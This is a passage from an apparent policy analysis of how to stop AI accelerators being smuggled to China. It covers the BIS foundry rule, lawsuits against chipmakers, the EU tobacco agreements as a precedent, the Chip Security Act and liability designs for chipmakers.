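BIS responded to the TSMC case with the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. The rule covers chips made with 14- or 16-nanometre or more advanced processes. Many of these chips go into phones and laptops, but foundries must presume each one is a restricted AI chip until they or another approved party shows otherwise.

A foundry can overcome the presumption in two main ways. It can show that BIS has approved the chip's designer or that the designer meets BIS's conditions. Or it can rely on confirmation that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The foundry can confirm the number itself if it packages the chip outside China, and otherwise an approved packaging firm can do so. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip of that kind can't pass as a phone processor. If neither route works, the foundry needs a licence.

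The transistor count is a good test because a false name on the order doesn't change it. A foundry also has relatively few customers to examine. TSMC has around 500 across all its processes, and only some of them order advanced chips. Foundries must send BIS quarterly reports, and BIS has a standard form for vetting certain designers.

The rule's legal basis became uncertain within months. In a letter dated 17 July 2026 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren argued that the presumption depends on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing. In her reading, a foundry could presume a chip was restricted and still not need a licence to send it to an intermediary in a third country.

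Moolenaar, a Republican, saw the same gap but thought the better reading kept the requirement in force. He wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout, and he asked BIS to confirm that it still applied. Both letters describe the same danger, but the foundries' apparent compliance suggests it was still mostly theoretical. BIS evidently considers the presumption still in force, since its November 2026 rule tightened it.

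The presumption hasn't ended evasion. The House Select Committee on China reports that Chinese firms use shell companies to get past foundries' checks, and lists this alongside the smuggling of finished accelerators. Warren also linked the TSMC case to possible diversion through Singapore and Malaysia. Both the committee and Warren treat foundries and accelerator sales as parts of one enforcement problem, and the two are similar in that a front company lies about the user in each.

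But a presumption would help less with accelerators than it does with foundries. A seller already knows that an H200 is restricted without counting its transistors. The uncertain facts are who will own it and where it will run, and the usual evidence is the kind of paperwork that Company-1's executives allegedly falsified. A seller required to prove that its buyer is legitimate would at least have to collect evidence before shipping, but that evidence would be as reliable as a transistor count only if it included a site visit or an independent check of ownership.

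### Ukrainian lawsuits against chip companies

Private plaintiffs have sued chipmakers for damages over diversion. In December 2025, Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks filed five lawsuits in Texas against Texas Instruments, Intel, AMD and the distributor Mouser Electronics. They say the companies' parts guided the missiles and drones that killed or injured people.

The plaintiffs are suing for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, so they don't need to prove that a company intended to supply Russia. The complaint, as quoted in the Texas Lawbook, alleges that "failures in the export-controls, sanctions-compliance and distributor-screening" of the companies let other parties divert their products to Russia and Iran. The plaintiffs say that government agencies, investigators and journalists had given the companies plenty of notice.

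The companies moved the suits to federal court within hours, and the court combined them. The plaintiffs first asked to return to state court but dropped that request on 18 February 2026, citing new evidence (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*).

*Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (Curriden, 2026) recounts the companies' arguments for dismissing the case at a hearing before Judge Sidney Fitzwater on 19 May. Tom Melsheimer, for Texas Instruments, said the plaintiffs had to show that the company's chips were in the particular weapons and that its misconduct had put them there. By the plaintiffs' own account, the missiles and drones contain chips from many manufacturers. Ashley Aull, for Intel, argued that federal export law leaves no room for a state negligence claim. The companies also said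 the plaintiffs had missed a two-year deadline.

The plaintiffs' lawyers answered that war suspends the deadline. On the standard of care, Robert Julian cited the federal guidance on knowing one's customer and watching for red flags. When Fitzwater asked how a court would decide what ordinary care required, Julian said, "Expert testimony and common sense." That leaves a manufacturer with little idea of how many distributors it must inspect. Julian also said the case did not affect foreign policy, but then relied on President Clinton's 1994 promise to Ukraine, which helps Intel's argument. Fitzwater did not rule at the hearing but said he would in the coming weeks.

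Other plaintiffs have since sued Ubiquiti, a New York network equipment company, in federal court in Manhattan. TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine* reports that the case is about long-range wireless links that Russian drone units allegedly relied on. A complete, branded device should be easier to trace to its maker than one chip among dozens on a missile's circuit board, but the plaintiffs would still have to connect the device to the attacks that harmed them.

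The lawsuits concern weapons parts, so extending them to Nvidia's AI accelerators is an inference. The first part of the causation argument would be easier for a plaintiff suing Nvidia, because many of the parts found in weapons are cheap and sold in huge numbers, while an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and has its own serial number. The last part would be harder. A missile has identifiable victims, but a diverted accelerator may be one of thousands that trained a model, which somebody else then used to plan an attack. The plaintiff would have to show that the attack would have gone differently without the diverted hardware. If Intel's argument about federal law succeeds, a similar state-law suit against Nvidia might fail before a court considered causation.

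### Cigarette makers that paid for seized goods

The European Union's agreements with tobacco companies came closest to holding a manufacturer responsible for what third parties did with its products. In the 1990s, smugglers brought large quantities of genuine Western cigarettes into Europe without paying tax. The European Community sued Philip Morris and other manufacturers in New York in 2000, accusing them of complicity in the smuggling. In July 2004, Philip Morris International settled without admitting liability, signing a 12-year agreement under which it expected to pay about $1.25 billion. Japan Tobacco's international arm signed a similar agreement in 2007, and British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco followed in 2010.

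Philip Morris agreed to vet its buyers and to supply each market only in amounts that matched plausible legal demand. It also marked its packaging so that officials could trace smuggled cigarettes to their intended market and first buyer. When authorities seized a load of at least 50,000 genuine Philip Morris cigarettes, the company owed the taxes that the smugglers had evaded, with higher payments if seizures in a year exceeded a set level.

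The authorities had to show only that the cigarettes were genuine, not that Philip Morris had known about the smuggling. This gave the company a reason to care what its customers' customers did. The test had two weaknesses. The company itself examined seized cigarettes to determine whether they were genuine or counterfeit, though governments could dispute its findings. Smugglers could also split their loads to stay below the threshold, which gave their suppliers some protection.

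A European Commission assessment in February 2016 found that the volume of genuine Philip Morris cigarettes seized by member states had fallen by about 85% between 2006 and 2014. It concluded that the Philip Morris agreement had met its aim of reducing smuggling of the company's products. But the overall illicit market had not shrunk. Smugglers had turned to other suppliers, especially makers of "cheap whites", little-known brands that are legal where they are made but produced largely for smuggling. Those makers had signed no agreement. The Commission let the Philip Morris agreement expire that July.

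The 85% fall probably overstates what the agreement achieved, since smugglers may have been switching to cheaper brands anyway. Still, the cigarettes of the company that had accepted responsibility largely disappeared from the seizures. The EU later replaced voluntary tracing with a legal requirement. Since 2019, every cigarette pack has needed a unique code, and manufacturers must pay independent companies to store the tracking data. Nvidia's serial numbers are at least as easy to trace, but Nvidia and its server makers hold the records themselves.

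The Commission's findings concern cigarettes, so applying them to accelerators is again an inference. Nvidia's products are traceable and it sells directly to few buyers, conditions that made the tobacco agreements practical. It also chooses whom to supply when chips are scarce, just as Philip Morris could limit deliveries to a market with suspiciously high demand.

A seizure payment is a weak way to hold chipmakers responsible because it depends on authorities seizing the chips. European police wanted to find smuggled cigarettes because their governments were losing tax. Chinese authorities have no such reason to seize accelerators, which are legal to sell in China, and American and Taiwanese agents can seize only those they intercept before they get there. Even if Nvidia had to pay $500,000 for each of the 56 servers seized in the Keelung case, the total would be $28 million, about 0.01%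 of its sales in its last full financial year. To change how Nvidia treats its customers, a seizure payment would have to be many times the value of the goods or cover chips that investigators trace to China without seizing them.

A shift like the one to cheap whites would be less of a problem for chips. A smoker who switches brands still deprives the government of tax, whereas a Chinese laboratory that has to switch from a smuggled B300 to a slower Huawei chip gets less computing power, which is the aim of the controls. A switch to smuggled AMD accelerators would defeat that aim, so an agreement would have to include AMD. Tobacco smugglers could find new suppliers because cigarette factories are cheap to set up, but very few companies can design an accelerator as good as Nvidia's, and nearly all of them depend on TSMC to make it.

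## Proposals for customer checks and liability

American law doesn't make chipmakers pay when others smuggle their chips without their knowledge, whereas the EU's agreement with Philip Morris made the company pay for smuggling of this kind. By early December 2026, however, Congress was close to giving chipmakers new duties. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, supported a set of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders needed only Scott's approval to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

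Two of the three bills concern what companies may sell. The AI Overwatch Act, championed by Senator Jim Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. The third, the Chip Security Act, deals with chips diverted after a lawful sale.

### The Chip Security Act

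Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, lead the bill in the House, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads it in the Senate, according to *Action Alert* (2026), an appeal for votes by the campaign group FDD Action. The original text, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given Commerce 180 days to require location checks on exported AI chips. It would also have required anyone holding a licence "or other authorization" to export the chips to tell BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Such reports are currently voluntary.

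The reporting duty in the 2025 text falls on whoever holds the licence, although the sponsors have described it as a duty on chipmakers, for example in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Smuggling Case Shows Urgent Need for Bipartisan Chip Security Act*. A chipmaker that sells boards to a server maker in Taiwan normally has no licence for the later sale to Malaysia, and in 2025 the server maker usually didn't need one either. If the servers had vanished from Johor, quite possibly nobody would have had to report it. Most sales to Malaysia now need a licence, but the server maker will usually hold it.

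An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee for the 2025 defence bill kept the reporting duty. The version for the 2026 bill, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would let Commerce leave it out. The department would have a year to write the rules, which "may include a reporting requirement".

If Commerce did include it, the 2026 trigger would be better than the 2025 one. A company would have to report whenever a required check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. Nvidia could have argued under the 2025 wording that Megaspeed's reluctance to open some boxes was not credible information, but under the 2026 wording a required site visit would fail if the boxes stayed shut. The newer trigger would still miss warnings from other sources, such as a bank's remark about a buyer's owners. Congress could use both triggers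 and apply them to everyone who sells or inspects the chips.

The 2026 text lets Commerce choose among several kinds of checks and vary them by region and company. The checks include regular audits at the buyer's site, timed signals to a trusted server, and statements by an American-headquartered company that all the chips under its control are accounted for. The text doesn't direct Commerce to require off switches or changes to the hardware, and it exempts foundries that don't design the chips.

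The proposal also exempts chips inside the United States. Hao Global, the Houston shell company, told Lenovo that its first order was for an American user, so the boards in that order would have needed no location check when Lenovo sold them. The duty to add one would have arisen on export, which only the smugglers knew about.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. In July the House passed its version of the whole defence bill by 216 to 212, according to Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final package. An important detail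 will be whether its text uses "may", which in a statute usually grants discretion rather than imposing a duty.

### Rewards for insiders and a register of chips

People inside a company often know about a diversion long before investigators do. In Taiwan, one Super Micro sales manager allegedly told another that he knew the sale was illegal. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025. It would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. A penalty as large as Applied Materials' $252 million would bring a reward of $25 million to $76 million. The bill is not one of the three that Scott approved.

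Because the reward comes out of a fine, it would attract few tips about shell companies, which can't pay one. It would mainly expose large sellers that ignore warnings, and it could prompt an engineer who had noticed that a customer's servers were dummies to report it. One drawback is that employees might skip their own compliance department and go straight to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays rewards in the same range, lets employees who report internally first keep their place in the queue if they come to the agency within 120 days.

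A register of chip ownership would help officials decide where to look. Tim Fist, then at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025 that BIS had no idea which chips to prioritise once they were overseas. Both versions of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. The 2025 version would let the department demand this information only from licence holders. The 2026 version extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips, including chipmakers that hold no licence.

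The register would need an entry for each board's serial number when the chipmaker sells it, and another each time the board changes hands. BIS could then see that Aperia, the Singapore group, was ordering from three server makers at once. It would also know whom to ask about a board that turned up in Shenzhen. But Company-1 would presumably have registered itself as the user of its servers, just as it allegedly did on Super Micro's forms. The Center for a New American Security's 2023 proposal therefore paired a chip registry with random inspections.

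### Know-your-customer duties and outside audits

A know-your-customer duty would require a seller to find out who will use the chips, even when nothing looks suspicious. Banks have had such duties for decades. An American bank generally has to identify anyone who owns 25% or more of a company that opens an account, but it has no general duty to investigate its customers' customers. A chipmaker required to verify a server's final user would therefore have to do more than a bank does.

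Bank-style customer checks could still be reasonable for large accelerator orders, because there are far fewer of them than bank payments. The server maker could check the buyer's ownership, funding and premises, and the chipmaker could repeat the check only for buyers that accumulate, say, 1,000 accelerators across all sellers. Copying the banks' 25% ownership threshold would be a mistake, since a Beijing company could hold 24% of a neocloud and still provide all its money.

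Commerce proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. The proposal applied to those providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have covered an independent neocloud in Singapore. The November 2026 rule covers such a company through its hardware, and the rule's "robust due diligence" language comes closest to a general know-your-customer duty for the trade.

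At the start of the December hearing, Scott asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript. One form of oversight would be a compulsory outside audit of the seller's compliance department and a sample of its buyers' data centres. The 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow audits of buyers but not require them.

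Who chooses the auditor affects how honest the audit is. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Data centre auditors face the same conflict of interest, and Company-1's executives allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could assign auditors from an approved list and charge the seller a standard fee.

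### Liability for ignoring red flags, and strict liability

All these designs specify what a company must do, whereas liability rules make it pay when chips are diverted and let it decide how to prevent that.

BIS can already treat an ignored red flag as evidence of knowledge, but it must still persuade a judge that the seller was aware of a high probability of a violation. Congress could make it an offence to ship advanced chips while a red flag is unresolved. BIS would then need to prove only that the seller had the warning and shipped without an adequate answer. This offence would fit the sales made after Nvidia heard of the Megaspeed investigation, if they continued after Nvidia's questions went unanswered. It would not cover a seller that received no warning because it never asked for the user's name.

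Strict liability would cover that seller too. The exporter already faces it for shipping to Malaysia without a required licence. A larger step would make the chipmaker pay whenever its product reaches a restricted buyer, however many companies handled it. Good records wouldn't protect the chipmaker, so it would have reason to devise checks that no regulator had thought of, and to sell less to risky regions if no check worked. But it would also pay for thefts and forgeries that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

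A safe harbour would excuse a company from liability if it had met a defined standard of care. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 works similarly. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, whether or not its managers knew, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which usually has the records.

Companies may do only what is on the list. If the standard for chips had been "two companies must confirm a site visit", the paperwork in the Taiwan case might have satisfied it, even though the visit never took place. A better standard would depend on facts that are harder to fake, such as whether delivered chips, identified by serial number, are reporting from the declared site before the next batch ships. A company should also stop meeting the standard as soon as it learns something that contradicts the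 paperwork.

### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

All the liability proposals ask one company to prevent another's crime. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, examined when this makes sense in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper, in this sense, is someone who can stop a wrongdoer by refusing to cooperate, as a pharmacist can by refusing a forged prescription. Kraakman set out four conditions:

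1. Punishing the wrongdoer directly isn't enough.
2. The gatekeeper doesn't already have sufficient reason to step in.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the wrongdoing reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the wrongdoing at reasonable cost.

Chip smuggling mostly meets the first condition. Shell companies have no assets to seize, and several of the accused are in countries that won't extradite them. The case is weaker for a neocloud with a real data centre, because it has assets and a business to lose, and BIS can punish it directly.

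A chipmaker has some reason of its own to be careful, because a scandal hurts its share price and it can sell scarce chips to other buyers. These incentives were apparently enough for Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed, but perhaps not enough for it to tell its server makers to do the same. Server makers have less reason to be careful because their margins are thinner, and a neocloud loses rent for every tenant it turns away.

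Chipmakers best meet the third condition, because a smuggler refused by Nvidia can try AMD but has few other options, provided that the refusal binds everyone who sells Nvidia's products. Server makers are easier to get around, since a smuggler refused by one can go to the next, as the group with the invented Thai buyers allegedly did. Neoclouds have a similar problem with their tenants, because a Chinese laboratory refused in Johor can try Jakarta. A neocloud that is itself smuggling its servers also can't be relied on to stop diversion.

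The fourth condition nearly reverses the ranking, because neoclouds know the most about the users and chipmakers know the least. A chipmaker can check large buyers at modest cost, but it would need a much bigger organisation to track every order for a dozen servers.

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) offers a simpler test, under which whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply bears its cost. For chips, this would make a different company responsible for each check. Nvidia can most cheaply add up one buyer's orders across several server makers, because those makers all buy from Nvidia. The server maker can most cheaply inspect the building if its technicians are going there anyway. Only the neocloud can cheaply find out who is renting the chips.

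Companies can reassign some tasks by contract, so the law doesn't have to assign every task perfectly. If Nvidia were liable for diversion, it could require server makers to inspect buyers and to reimburse it if they failed to. The reverse is much harder, because a liable server maker couldn't make Nvidia reveal what rival server makers were selling to the same customer. That favours giving the chipmaker at least the duties that involve combining information from several sellers.

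### How large a penalty would deter a chipmaker

Suppose a chipmaker receives a $300 million order that it believes is headed for a restricted buyer. At a 70% gross margin, it earns $210 million by filling the order. The maximum civil penalty is twice the order's value, or $600 million. A company that cared only about money would refuse if the expected penalty exceeded the profit:

chance of penalty × $600 million > $210 million

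chance of penalty > 35%

The size of the order cancels out, so the result depends only on the margin divided by the penalty as a multiple of the order's value, here 0.70 ÷ 2. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

| Seller of a $300 million order | Gain from selling | Loss if penalised | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker, 70% margin, penalty of twice the value | $210m | $600m | 35% |
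| Same, penalty of half the value | $210m | $150m | Cannot deter |
| Same, penalty of four times the value | $210m | $1,200m | 17.5% |
| Same as the first row, plus limits on exports that cost $2 billion in profit | $210m | $2,600m | 8% |
| Chipmaker that can resell the chips at a 5% loss | $15m | $600m | 2.5% |
| Server maker, 11% margin | $33m | $600m | 5.5% |
| Shell company with $5 million, reselling at 1.5 times cost | $150m | $5m | Cannot deter |

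The chance in the last column is smaller than the chance that someone discovers the diversion, because investigators must also trace the chips to the seller and BIS must prove whatever the law requires. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Even if BIS penalised the chipmaker in every detected case, the chance of a penalty would be 25%, below the 35% needed. If BIS could prove knowledge in only a fifth of those cases, the chance would fall to 5%, and the penalty would have to be $4.2 billion, or 14 times the value of the order. Removing the need to prove knowledge could therefore deter chipmakers more than doubling the fines would.

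The row about resale may be the most realistic one while chips are scarce. A chipmaker with a queue of buyers that refuses one of them loses only the cost of the delay and of finding a replacement, rather than $210 million. Even a small chance of a penalty should then be enough to deter it from supplying a doubtful buyer. If it still does, poor information or a sales manager's bonus is a likelier explanation than the company's profits. The temptation to supply doubtful buyers will grow when supply catches up with demand.

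Losing all export rights would be a far bigger threat. If that cost a chipmaker $50 billion in profit, a 0.4% chance of it happening would outweigh the $210 million. But executives may doubt that the government would cripple a company on which much of the American AI industry depends. If they think there is only a 1% chance that BIS would take away those rights after finding a violation, the threat adds $500 million to the expected loss from a finding, and the chance of a finding needed to outweigh the $210 million falls from 35% to 19%.

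Chipmakers are usually less sure about the buyer than assumed so far, and the law should encourage them to find out. Suppose an order has a 2% chance of being diverted, and a $50,000 inspection would halve that chance. The inspection would reduce the expected penalty by up to $6 million (1% of $600 million). But it would also have a 1% chance of exposing a smuggler and losing the chipmaker its $210 million profit, an average loss of $2.1 million. If the reduction in the expected penalty is smaller than this loss plus the fee, the chipmaker has a financial reason to skip the inspection.

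### Objections to stricter duties

#### Cost and delay for honest buyers

In July 2025, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association told Congress that tracking could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", according to Transformer. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) gives supporters at most a partial reply, because its estimate leaves out most of the cost of location checks and audits. The office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million to 2031, and private companies to spend less than $214 million a year on the bill's mandates. The private figure covers only requests for information from companies that don't need a licence, because the office doesn't count new licence conditions as mandates.

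Delay probably costs buyers more than the checks do. If $300 million worth of servers lose their value evenly over four years, each idle week costs about $1.4 million. Sellers can avoid most of the delay by inspecting the site during the buyer's wait for the chips, which often lasts months anyway. The 2026 text also calls for Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips that carry security mechanisms, and faster licences could save honest buyers more time than the checks take.

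Some critics said the original 180-day deadline was impossible to meet because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. The later version allows a year and rules out mandatory hardware changes, which resolves most of that complaint.

Sellers facing strict liability might refuse to supply new neoclouds because a young company has no track record. A safe harbour would help, as would a deposit that the buyer gets back once location data shows the servers are in the right building.

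#### Pressure not to look

If the law punishes only knowledge, a seller that asks customers questions can expose itself to liability. A company that inspects a customer's site and finds accelerators still in unopened boxes has reason to suspect diversion, while one that never inspects can say it knew nothing. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge, but it's hard to prove that a company chose not to look rather than lacked the time.

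Strict liability removes the advantage of ignorance, but a company may monitor less if the violations it uncovers lead to its own punishment, as Jennifer Arlen and Kraakman argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997). They recommended reducing the penalty for companies that monitor and report. The penalties for Bosch and Applied Materials suggest how large the discount might be. On a $300 million diversion, a company that cooperated would pay $150 million at Bosch's rate, while one that did not would pay $600 million at Applied Materials' rate. A company that considered only the fines would report the diversion if it saw more than a 25% chance of BIS finding out otherwise. If detection rates are as low as Epoch AI believes, the discount may need to be larger. BIS could also fine companies for skipping a required check even if no chips were diverted, so that they would gain nothing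 by failing to look.

#### Customers turning to rivals

Foreign buyers might prefer chips that don't report to an American company, but at present they would give up a lot of performance by switching. FDD Action quotes McGuire's estimate that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in early 2026, and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. The bill covers AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, so buyers can't avoid its requirements by switching between the two.

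That could change if Chinese chips improve, so the 2026 text would require Commerce to assess foreign competitors every year. Commerce could waive the requirements, but only after finding that they harm both competitiveness and national security and that its other powers have not solved the problem. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. A waiver would therefore be slow, which the sponsors probably want because chip companies would lobby hard for one.

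#### Privacy

A register of every chip's location and user would be a tempting target for spies, and it would give the American government a good deal of information about other countries' computing capacity. Some countries also restrict sending such data abroad. The sponsors have partly addressed these concerns. The 2025 text required Commerce to study ways of verifying what chips are computing and of altering smuggled chips. The 2026 text drops both requirements. It also requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries with data localisation laws and to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity. Commerce could reduce the risk further by recording only the country and the responsible company, and looking up the exact building only when a check fails.

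#### A chipmaker's power over its customers

If server makers had to give Nvidia the name of every large buyer, they would disclose their customers to a competitor, because Nvidia also sells complete systems and runs its own cloud service. Nvidia could approach those buyers directly, or use compliance as a pretext for refusing one that also orders from AMD. A customer that Nvidia wrongly suspects may have no other supplier.

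This is a good reason to limit how Nvidia uses the information. Server makers could send the names to BIS or an independent clearing house, which would add up the orders and tell Nvidia only which buyers need checking. Nvidia would have to keep its compliance staff separate from sales. It would also have to give refused customers a reason and a chance to answer it, except where that would warn a suspect. Buyers should also be able to appeal to someone outside the company. BIS would have to act promptly for this to work, but it took 17 months to list Megaspeed after inspecting it.

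### Nvidia's position

Nvidia's public position has moved closer to that of the bills' sponsors. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. If Foster's account is right, the association told Congress that tracking might be infeasible while its most important member on the subject thought it was feasible.

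When Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence, it also said that it supports legislation to provide "statutory authorization for the new remote access rules". Such legislation would be useful because BIS long held that renting out computing power was not an export, and a court might question how far it can regulate renting under the existing statute. The AI Overwatch Act contains language on remote access, and the House passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026. Nvidia gives up fairly little by supporting such a law, since the neoclouds would have to do most of the checking and Nvidia's competitors would face the same rules. Nvidia also offered to work with Congress and the administration on smuggling.

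Senators were sceptical of the change. Faisal reports that Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against his earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, and asked Huang, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. Nvidia's lobbying on the reporting duty and on Commerce's rules will give a better idea of whether the company has changed its position.

Foster intends to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require an advanced chip to verify that it has an operating licence before it could connect. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted unlicensed chips to be unable to start up. This is the only proposal that could make a chip useless after it reached Shenzhen, which would reduce the price a smuggler could charge. But it is technically harder than checking a chip's location, and it would require something close to the remote off switch that Nvidia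 has promised customers it will never build.
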